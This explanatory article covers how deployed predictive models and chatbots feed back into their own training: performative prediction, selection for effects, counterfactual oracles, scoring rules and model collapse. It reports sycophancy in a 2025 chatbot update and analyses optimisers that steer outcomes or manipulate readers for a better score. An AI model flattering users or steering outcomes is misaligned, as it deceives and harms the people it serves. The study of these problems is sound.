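# How deployment feedback makes predictive models sensitive to their own consequences

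## How a deployed model's outputs return to its training

A predictive model is a program that estimates something unknown from something known, such as how long a visitor will watch a video or which word comes next in a text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start out as next-word predictors. They learn by copying patterns in text, which doesn't reward them for the effects of their outputs. Once a company deploys a model, people read its outputs, act on them, publish them and click the buttons underneath them. Some of the resulting records end up in the training data of the same model or its successor. A deployment feedback loop is any causal path from a deployed model's outputs, through the world, to the data or decisions that shape the model or its successor.

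Some of these loops only change the material that the next model copies. Others involve selection for effects, which is any process that makes a behaviour more common in a model or its successors because of what that behaviour caused in the world. For example, the next version of a model may give a reply more often because that reply pleased its reader. The main question about deployment feedback is when a system that began as an imitator becomes subject to selection for effects.

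### Training by imitation and training by reward

Developers train a model by adjusting its numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit a set of examples. Imitation means training a model to give high probability to the examples in a dataset, regardless of what those examples led to. Pre-training, the first and largest stage for a language model, is imitation of text from across the internet. Supervised fine-tuning is a shorter stage of imitation, in which the developer supplies good replies and the model learns to predict them word by word.

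Take an imaginary writing assistant. It reads a user's draft and gives one of two kinds of reply: a plain one that names the draft's faults, or a flattering one. Suppose that 10% of the replies in its training examples flatter, and let q be the share of flattering replies that the model itself produces. Leaving aside differences between drafts, the average loss in the form that language models use is

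−[0.1 ln q + 0.9 ln(1 − q)].

This is lowest at q = 0.1, where it is about 0.325. It rises to 0.362 for a model that flatters in 20% of its replies and 0.693 for one that flatters in 50%. Training therefore pushes the assistant towards flattering in 10% of its replies, which is already its rate at the start. The formula has no term for what users did after reading a reply, so the best-fitting share would still be 10% whether flattery doubled subscriptions or ruined users' novels.

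Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The model writes a reply, the reply receives a score called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from people. People cannot score millions of replies, so developers usually have them judge a sample, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings or reactions and supply the scores from then on. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then have the language model generate replies and optimise it against the reward model's ratings. Fine-tuning on examples trains the model to reproduce a specific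 response, whereas fine-tuning on human feedback trains it towards better responses and away from worse ones.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this second method rewards outputs for their effects on the people who evaluate them. In that narrow sense, it selects for effects before the product has any users. But with hired raters, the effect is a preference recorded during a labelling job. After deployment, ordinary users take the raters' place, bringing their own moods, habits and reasons for coming back.

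Most deployed systems are also retrained. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes this as training on newly generated data, deploying the result and repeating the process indefinitely.

### The assumption that the data stand still

Machine learning theory usually treats data as draws from a fixed source, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe as "impervious to any model's predictions". This assumption is nearly true for a weather model, because a forecast of rain does not change the weather. It fails for a traffic service, because when the service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Hardt's list of cases where people react to predictions includes election polls, credit scores, chatbots and AI assistants. Researchers call the study of such cases performative prediction.

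*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender whose developers measure it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it predicts its users better or because its users become easier to predict, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

Accounts differ on how far language models have moved away from a fixed source of training data. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant practice as offline, meaning that developers gather annotations or build simulated environments, train the model, and discard the experience it accumulates in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead lists monitoring and updating after deployment as a normal stage of development, in which developers gather user feedback, track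 performance metrics and often keep fine-tuning. The second description fits consumer chatbots better. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one ChatGPT model in about a year, and at least one of them involved training on users' ratings.

### Four routes back

A deployed model's outputs can affect later training in four ways. They can change the users or outcomes that later training data describes, or enter that data unfiltered. Users or developers can also keep or reward outputs according to how people react to them, and people can use live metrics to choose which model to ship. These routes often operate together, but only some favour an output because of its effects.

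A user who has got used to a writing assistant's praise may start asking it for encouragement instead of criticism, and her new requests go into the logs. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models this as a sequence of turns in which user i sends a prompt P_it at turn t and the model returns a response R_it. In the general version, each can depend on everything earlier in the conversation; the main results assume that each depends only on the message just before it. The same notation covers turns within one chat and a series of separate chats. If people behave anything like this, a log of prompts records what they ask of this particular assistant after using it, and a developer who treats the log as a neutral sample of human needs will be wrong by an unknown amount.

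There is decent evidence that assistants change what people write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays by unaided people with essays that a model had helped with or mostly generated, and found that extensive use of AI produced a 70% change in argumentative stance, from for or against to neutral. The evidence that people themselves change is weaker. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examined 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts, using unscripted speech because it isn't copied from a chatbot, and found shifts towards words that language models favour. The study leaves open whether exposure to AI caused the shifts or the language was already moving that way.

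The outputs can also go directly into later training data, mostly through the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for their detectors' error rates. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. It ranges from 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains to 27.5% on the least linked, which include small-business and personal sites.

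Those are shares of what a crawler can reach. Developers filter and deduplicate before they train, so the share that a new model learns from may be quite different, and much of it will be other companies' output. Suppose the writing assistant's users post its replies on public pages without regard to tone. About 10% of the posted replies are flattering, and a successor that learns to copy them will flatter at roughly the same rate, apart from random variation. Completely unfiltered return is a limiting case, because people tend to publish the text they like.

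Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, ran a small experiment on the combined effect of a changing user base and training on a model's own text. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to continue news articles, then trained it for three more rounds. Left-leaning articles represented the group the model was assumed to serve badly, and they supplied fewer of the prompts each round. The share of right-leaning continuations rose from 0.56 to 0.60 when each round used real text, and to 0.71 when it used the model's own text. So the departing users accounted for a modest shift and the recycled text for most of the rest. Wang and colleagues imposed the departures on a fixed schedule because they had no access to real user data, and the size of the effect in a live product is unknown.

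User reactions affect training more directly when they determine which outputs it favors. Products record signals such as a thumbs-up, a continued chat, or a code edit that the user keeps. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes such feedback as one way providers monitor and refine deployed systems, and as a cheap supplement to their own limited testing. Developers can also turn these signals into a reward, as OpenAI did in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company withdrew it a few days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was one of several changes that together weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery.

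Alternatively, the developer can keep the outputs that users liked as new training examples and drop the others. The model then trains by imitating those examples. If flattering replies get more thumbs-ups than plain ones, the writing assistant's next dataset will contain more than 10% flattery, and a model that copies it faithfully will flatter more, even though the loss function is the same as before.

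Dong and colleagues propose a method that uses no reward. A model plays simple text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, and writes down general lessons from the games' descriptions of what happened, such as a move hitting a wall or leading into a hole. A copy of the model that is given the lessons then serves as a teacher, and training pushes the model to match the teacher's replies without being given the lessons. Performance improved over successive rounds. Moves that reach the goal become more common because of what earlier moves brought about, so the effects of a model's outputs can enter its training even without a reward score. So far, this result is limited to small models and grid puzzles.

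The last route is the choice of which model to release, which leaves the training data unchanged. Before a release, companies often run an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their responses with those of users who keep the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some of its expert testers said the April 2025 update felt slightly off, but users in the test seemed to like it, and the company released it. Suppose the makers of the writing assistant have two candidates, both trained purely by imitation on slightly different examples, and one flatters users 10% of the time and the other 15%. If they release whichever brings more users back, and the 15% version wins, flattery has increased because of its effect on users, even though no user's reaction entered the training data.

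### Predicting effects, undergoing selection for them, and aiming at them

Arguments about these loops often run together three properties that can come apart.

A model can predict the effects of its own outputs. When asked how likely a novelist is to give up after one of its harsh replies, a well-trained writing assistant will give a sensible estimate, much as it would for a harsh reply from a human editor. Bengio and colleagues class such forecasts as predictions about the world, and distinguish them from choices that serve a preferred outcome. These forecasts can be accurate without influencing which reply the assistant gives.

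A training process may select even a very simple model for its effects. For example, a program whose only adjustable number sets how much of its output is flattery would undergo selection if thumbs-up clicks raised that number, even if the program had no concept of a user.

A model may also choose a reply because it expects the reply to have some effect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, defines a motivation as a computation inside the system that favours actions it believes will lead to some result. The essay argues that selection tends to strengthen whatever computations caused the selected behaviour, and that several different computations can cause the same behaviour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives examples. One system might seek reward itself, while another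 might seek long-run power and treat good scores as a means to it. A third might have only an assortment of habits that happened to be rewarded in training, such as saying sycophantic things. All three could behave identically until circumstances change.

This matters if the writing assistant's users tire of praise and begin to reward sharp criticism. An assistant that flatters merely out of habit will continue until further training weakens the habit, whereas one that aims at approval will switch to criticism as soon as it notices the change. The two assistants' logs from before the change could look exactly alike.

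An aim can also arise without selection for effects. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a model that imitates human writing also picks up human drives. Programmers can also take a predictor with no aims and add code that queries it for the likely result of each possible action, then takes the action with the best result. Selection can also fail to produce the behaviour it favours. According to the essay on behavioural selection, many current models probably never try certain ways of cheating for reward, and training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. This is why the assistant's flattery starts at a 10% share, since users could not reward flattery if there were none.

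Of the three, selection for effects is the easiest to establish from outside the model. A developer can check its own records to see which data it kept, what it rewarded and how it chose between versions, which together determine whether training favours outputs for what they caused. Whether a model aims at something depends on its internal workings, which researchers can read only in part.

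## Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory alone could never forecast an economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so undermine itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954. The three treated the outcome as a function R of the published forecast, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked whether some forecast y satisfies y = R(y) and therefore comes true after publication. At least one does if R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The graph of R is then an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

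So an accurate public forecast exists, at least in principle, but how to find it and whether anyone would like the result are separate questions. They become practical when a company retrains a model on data that the model has already influenced.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized performative prediction in machine learning. Their central concept is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the problem reduces to ordinary machine learning.

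A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In this formula, ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on case z, and E denotes an average. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Stability compares all models on the data produced by the deployed one, whereas optimality evaluates each model on the data that its own deployment would produce, so a model can have either property without the other.

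Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced. In symbols, θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ). A model is stable if retraining returns it unchanged, so stability is easy to check by collecting current data, refitting, and seeing whether another model fits better. Optimality is much harder to certify, because current data contain no information about how the world would respond to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data collected under them give no reason to change them.

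### A lender's forecast, worked through

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges more interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a lender makes a single forecast p of the default rate for a group of similar borrowers and uses it to set their interest. If the forecast were zero, 30% of them would default. Each ten percentage points added to the forecast raises the true default rate by five, so the true rate is 0.3 + 0.5p.

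The lender's first forecast, based on records from before it used forecasts, is a default rate of 0.30. Interest goes up, and 45% of the borrowers default. The lender retrains and announces 0.45, and the default rate rises to 0.525. Each round halves the distance between the forecast and 0.6, where it settles because it matches the default rate it produces. Twice as many borrowers now default as before, yet the forecast is accurate when compared with the records. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a more general version of this difficulty, constructing predictors that shape their data and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

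Now suppose that the lender minimises performative risk instead. Let the outcome be 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be the squared difference between outcome and forecast. If the true rate is r, the expected loss is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term is the forecast's error. The second is the uncertainty that remains about any single borrower even when the forecast is right. It is largest when half of the borrowers default and zero when all or none do. Substituting 0.3 + 0.5p for r reduces the expression to 0.30 − 0.10p, which falls as the forecast rises, so the best available forecast is 1.0. That forecast moves the default rate to 0.8 and scores 0.20, against 0.24 for the stable forecast. The error term rises from 0 to 0.04, but the uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

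| Forecast | Default rate it produces | Loss on data from the 0.6 forecast | Loss after its own deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.2625 | 0.255 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The forecast of 1.0 does badly on existing records, with a loss of 0.40. All of its advantage comes from the change it makes to the borrowers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk accordingly into the loss on current data, which a model reduces by learning, and the change in loss when the data move, which it reduces by steering. Retraining follows the effects of earlier forecasts because each new fit takes the latest default rate as given, whereas optimising performative risk steers those effects by comparing forecasts on the default rates they bring about. If the lender deployed 1.0 and then returned to ordinary retraining, its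 forecasts would fall to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 on their way back to 0.6.

A learner can discover that steering outcomes lowers its loss, even without knowing the formula. The lender could try 0.55 on some groups of borrowers and 0.65 on others, find average losses of about 0.245 and 0.235, and then try higher values. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses methods of this kind, which perturb the deployed model to estimate how the data respond. An outer loop that chooses among deployed models by their results can also lead to steering, even if nobody intends it.

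The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes that whoever deploys a model usually wants low performative risk. It treats stability mainly as an easier proxy for that goal, though it acknowledges that there are reasons to prefer stability. In the lender's case, the stable model seems clearly better than the optimal one, which gains 0.04 in accuracy score but puts another fifth of the borrowers into default.

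### When retraining settles

Retraining converged in this example because the borrowers' response was mild enough. Perdomo and colleagues state this condition with three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions with the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When the loss curves sharply, a small shift in the data moves the best fit only slightly. The smoothness β is a maximum for how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change.

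If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the lender, ε is 0.5 and squared error has γ = β = 2, so the distance should at least halve every round, and it halved. A related result limits the distance between stable and optimal models to 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For the lender, this limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4.

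Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose all drivers take a road if the forecast chance of a jam is below one half and avoid it otherwise. A forecast of 0 causes a jam, so the next forecast is 1, which empties the road, and the forecasts alternate forever. No stable forecast exists because the drivers' response jumps at one half, and the theorem from the 1950s applies only to responses without jumps. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can oscillate when the loss has no curvature, however weak the response is. The losses of large neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so their theorem does not guarantee that retraining a chatbot will settle.

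People also may not respond smoothly to changes in a model. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, the blogger Jessica gives the example of a person who supervises a model's decisions. A small change to the model's parameters may improve its accuracy but clash with what the supervisor expects. She may then stop trusting the model and make every decision herself, which changes the outcomes a great deal.

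Recent results rely on weaker assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learner reaches stability whenever its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) aim to reach stability with few deployments, because each one is an experiment on real people. Their guarantee is for a randomised form of stability, and to extend it to one fixed predictor they again have to assume a well-behaved loss and weak effects.

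All of these results treat the model as the only thing that moves the data. Lee and Zrnic add an outside influence, by letting the data at time t come from the mixture

(1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that the model cannot affect and αₜ is its share. Suppose that the law fixes the interest of half the borrowers, and that 30% of them default whatever the forecast. The overall rate becomes 0.3 + 0.25p, retraining settles at 0.4 instead of 0.6, and each round removes three-quarters of the gap. In general the condition loosens to ε < γ/[(1 − α)β], with α the smallest outside share in any round, so a half share of unaffected borrowers lets the others respond twice as strongly before the guarantee fails.

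However, Pₜ can drift. If a recession raises defaults among the protected borrowers, the stable forecast moves too, and each retrained model is one step behind it. Lee and Zrnic show that the total loss from this lag grows with the distance the stable point travels. Retraining can therefore handle slow drift but does badly when outside conditions are erratic. The lender also can't assume that a rising default rate in its records comes from the recession, because its own forecasts could be the cause.

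### Which way an optimiser steers

In the mixed population, the optimal forecast is 0.35, below the stable forecast of 0.4. Moving to the optimal forecast reduces the lender's loss only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.239. The lender now gains by lowering its forecast instead of raising it because the default rate is under one half, so fewer defaults mean less uncertainty.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out the general pattern for yes-or-no outcomes whose true rate responds linearly to the forecast. When the true rate moves towards the forecast, the learner exaggerates its forecast, which pushes the rate towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the true rate moves by at least half of any change in the forecast, the learner predicts exactly 0 or 1. The lender's original case is exactly at this one-half threshold.

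Whether a forecast that changes its own outcome does harm depends on what it is about. Tsoy and colleagues consider a company that estimates how often its drug works. Because of a placebo effect, the drug works better on patients who believe in it. If the drug already helps more than half of patients, minimising performative risk leads the company to overstate its efficacy. More patients recover, but doctors find it harder to tell which drug on the market is best.

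Traffic forecasts have the opposite effect, since drivers avoid the road that the forecast recommends to everyone else. Here the learner moves its forecast towards 50% so that the drivers' reaction evens out the traffic less. Tsoy and colleagues compare this learner with a naive forecaster that repeats the last observed rate. In their single-round model, the naive forecaster is less accurate and shifts the traffic more. Optimising performative risk is therefore not always more disruptive than naive forecasting, although it is when people follow the forecast.

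Timing also matters. Some forecasts, such as a congestion estimate that a service updates every few minutes, are scored before anyone has reacted to them. With a single round of this kind, the honest forecast is optimal. With two rounds, the learner distorts the first forecast to make the second outcome easier to predict, then reports the second honestly. It has an incentive to steer only because the later score counts too. Tsoy and colleagues also ran simulations in which the learner did not know how people would respond. After some exploration, it settled on the forecasts that the theory predicts.

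### Several forecasts that would all come true

The topic page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* on the discussion site LessWrong defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that makes itself more likely. Every forecast the lender made fits that loose definition, but only 0.6 was a fixed point, a forecast equal to the rate it produces. Other situations have several fixed points, and something has to determine which one occurs.

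Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money on the strength of it, and the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The subtracted part is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and retrains on what happens to them. If its first forecast is 0.50, the true probability is 0.476, and later forecasts fall towards 0.1. If its first forecast is 0.70, the true probability is 0.718, and later forecasts rise towards 0.9. The forecasts stay at 0.6 only if they start exactly there. A modest mistake in the first forecast can therefore decide whether most of the banks survive, even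 though the procedure never compares the two outcomes.

A learner that minimises squared error after deployment does compare the fixed points, and 0.1 and 0.9 tie with a loss of 0.09. But the learner can also issue forecasts that are not fixed points. Its best choice is 1.0, a forecast that a bank run is certain, which drives the true probability to 0.946 and gives a loss of 0.054. The best forecast at the low end, about 0.03, gives a loss of 0.078. The learner's objective doesn't favour bank runs, but the curve happens to leave less uncertainty at the high end.

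Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) presents an unresolved argument about which of these pictures fits a learning machine. A company has built a general-purpose predictor, and an intern objects that several predictions might come true if the machine made them, so it would have to choose between them. A mathematician answers that the training only adjusts outputs to be more like past observations. It does not pursue reward strategically, and it could cycle without ever reaching a self-fulfilling prophecy. An economist compares the machine's competing internal strategies to traders in a prediction market, who profit from events that the others failed to foresee and so have a reason to bring some about.

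Each character describes a different kind of system. The mathematician is right about plain retraining, where the starting point and how people respond determine the outcome. The intern's worry applies to a system that searches through possible forecasts and checks what each would lead to. Such a system needs a rule for choosing among them, and that rule could favour anything. The economist's picture applies only to a system whose parts gain influence by outscoring one another.

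In practice it may be hard to tell which kind of predictor one has. If a man tends to do whatever the predictor expects, and often asks it what he will do next, its predictions make his habits a little more regular. Retraining picks up this regularity, and the next predictions reinforce it. Over time this leads to a self-fulfilling forecast, even though neither the man nor the predictor searched for one.

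### Scoring the predictor only when nobody reads the answer

One remedy is to remove the forecast's effect from its score. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They assume the worst case, an oracle of unlimited ability that will manipulate its readers if that raises its reward.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design for a counterfactual oracle, a random event called an erasure occurs with some small probability each time the oracle answers. If the erasure occurs, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If it does not occur, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down, and people then read the answer. Because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer, its best policy is to report what would happen if nobody read it. Bengio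 and colleagues pursue a similar indifference to consequences in their Scientist AI design, through predictions about interventions.

If the lender sets interest in erased rounds as if the forecast were zero, the oracle learns to forecast a default rate of 0.30 in every round. Training doesn't reward it for pushing borrowers into default. But whenever the lender uses the forecast, the true rate is 0.45, so the forecast is 15 percentage points too low.

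Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same pattern when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. A company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero in rounds where its predictions were erased before anyone read them, and stayed well above zero in rounds where people could read them.

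The design also limits what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The oracle learns only from erased rounds, which must be rare for it to be useful. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer. *Contest*, a call for good questions to ask such systems, concedes that the answer "might not even mean anything real to us", since it concerns a world we do not live in.

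Training a model with a reward that doesn't depend on readers' reactions also may not produce the intended indifference to them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they make the model ignore the consequences of its predictions. How far they do so depends on exactly which counterfactual the designers use and on how the model represents it internally.

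### Changing the scoring rule

Another remedy keeps the forecast public and changes how it is scored. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her true beliefs. Squared error and the logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models are both proper. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues study how much of the guarantee holds when it does, and they count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point.

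For any strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a situation with a single fixed point, and people who respond only weakly, in which a forecast other than the fixed point scores better. They also show that this is typical under fairly mild assumptions, and that an optimal forecast is honest only by coincidence. Logarithmic loss gives the lender a less extreme incentive to misreport than squared error does, because its penalty for false certainty has no limit, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Under logarithmic loss, the best forecast is about 0.82, which produces a default rate of 0.71 and a loss of 0.638, compared with 0.673 for the honest forecast of 0.6.

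The size of the distortion depends on how strongly people respond. For squared error and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the optimal forecast misses the true probability by at most half the slope of the response. For the lender, that limit is 0.25 and the actual miss is 0.20. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each. The straight-line distance between the five forecast probabilities and the five that resulted averaged 0.10 when the forecast was optimal. These were toy models with linear responses, so the figure gives only a rough idea of what to expect elsewhere.

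When there are only two possible outcomes, designers who know a limit on how strongly people respond to a forecast can build a scoring rule that brings the optimal forecast as close to honest as they like. The rule makes the penalty for errors rise exponentially along the probability scale, so a small error near two-thirds may be penalized far more than the same error near one-half. A model trained on it might become much worse at predicting probabilities in the range where penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this degree of protection has the same defect.

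The fix also does not make the forecaster indifferent between fixed points. It will favour either the highest or the lowest, depending on how its designers built the rule, so the newspaper's AI would still aim for a run probability of about 0.9 or about 0.1. With three or more outcomes, as in an election with three candidates, no such rule exists. Some error has to remain, and when the outcome responds weakly to the forecast, that error grows at least in proportion to the strength of the response.

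Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, tries competition between experts instead. In his example, a decision-maker asks an expert how likely each of two plans is to succeed, then adopts the one she rates higher. The true chances are 50% and 25%, and the expert receives a logarithmic score for her prediction about the adopted plan. If she falsely puts the first plan at 20%, the decision-maker adopts the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and she can expect a higher score. Hudson proposes asking two experts and rewarding each with her own score minus the other's. Switching to a more predictable plan then raises both scores equally, so neither expert benefits. Training on this objective removed previously learned manipulation in a toy environment. The central proof assumes that both experts know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

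The remaining option in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper is to stop optimising the forecast and its effect together. The learner treats the current outcome probabilities as given, fits its forecast to them and repeats. Under suitable conditions it reaches a fixed point, though not because of the score it would earn there. This is ordinary retraining, so the newspaper's forecast still ends at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it started. They suggest using such a predictor only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. The lender's forecast has a single fixed point, but it is undesirable because 60% of the borrowers default.

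## Models trained on their own outputs: random drift and selection by curation

The lender's records contained a real outcome for each borrower, even though its forecasts had influenced that outcome. A model trained on its own earlier writing has no such outcome to correct it, because it produced the training examples itself. The effect of this training depends on whether anyone selects among the outputs before they become training data.

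### Drift

Suppose the makers of the writing assistant train a new version to imitate 100 of its replies, chosen at random, and then repeat the process with the new version's replies. On average, each version flatters as often as the one before it, but a random sample of 100 replies seldom contains exactly ten flattering ones. The standard deviation, which measures how far samples typically fall from the average, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. If 13 of the 100 replies flatter, the next version flatters in 13% of its replies, and the next sample varies around 13%. The share changes at random from version to version, with no preferred direction, which population geneticists call drift.

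The share of flattery eventually reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, because a model that exactly copies a sample with no flattery will never flatter again, and one that copies a sample of only flattery will always flatter. Across many runs of the whole process, the average share would stay at 10%, so flattery must take over in 10% of runs. A run takes about 65 rounds on average to reach either end. With 10,000 replies a round, each step is only about 0.3 points and the average wait is about 6,500 rounds, so drift hardly matters for common behaviours in large datasets.

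Rare behaviours are more easily lost. A kind of reply that makes up one in a thousand is missing from about 90% of samples of 100. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the outputs of earlier models pollute the training data of later ones. In early collapse, a model loses information about improbable cases at the edges of the distribution, and by late collapse it bears little resemblance to the original data and often produces much less variety. They prove that if a bell curve is refitted each round to a fixed number of its own samples, its spread shrinks to zero with probability 1, while its expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

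Sampling is only one source of error. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Unlike pure sampling error, these errors can push the model in a consistent direction.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had the model continue each block, and trained the next generation on the continuations. When they kept none of the original text, later generations became worse at predicting it. These generations also produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and some that it would never have produced. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance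 fell only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

Old web pages mostly stay up when new ones appear, whereas the most pessimistic version of this process discards all earlier data at every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the data each round and adding the new outputs to everything collected so far. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on very simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they kept the earlier data.

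Keeping the original stories helped the accumulating models in a way that more data alone did not. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead replaced the old data with ever larger sets of purely synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real" here means only that the stories did not come from the loop.

A simple linear model shows why accumulating data helps. Each time the model is refitted, noise in the latest synthetic data adds some error. If those data replace all earlier data, every round adds the same amount, one unit, so ten rounds add ten units. If data accumulate, the batch at round i is only 1/i of the training set and adds 1/i² units. The total is about 1.55 units after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. If each round instead replaces the data with an ever larger synthetic set, round i adds 1/i units, and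 the total grows slowly but without limit.

The writing assistant benefits in the same way. If its makers keep the first 100 examples and add 100 new replies each round, the flattering share still averages 10%, and its standard deviation never exceeds about 2.4 points, even after thousands of rounds.

A model can still be poor even when its error is limited. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models called variational autoencoders on photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. Later models still varied the apparent sex of the faces but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a related finding that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone.

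Recent work has moved from whether collapse happens to how much real data is needed to prevent it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when a model trains exclusively on synthetic data. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a 2025 proof shows that keeping any fixed share of real data in each generation limits how far the model can move from the true distribution. But that limit can be too loose to help. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, learned a simple artificial distribution with 10% fresh data each round, and its outputs still dispersed as errors built up. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) analyses a bell curve refitted to all the real and synthetic data gathered so far, and gives a condition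 under which the estimates converge to the true values even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

These results suggest that language models are unlikely to collapse completely as long as developers keep their older text and people still write most new pages. The loss of rare material is a more realistic worry, because a model can have a low average error and still leave rare details, such as glasses, out of its output entirely.

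### A direction without any selection

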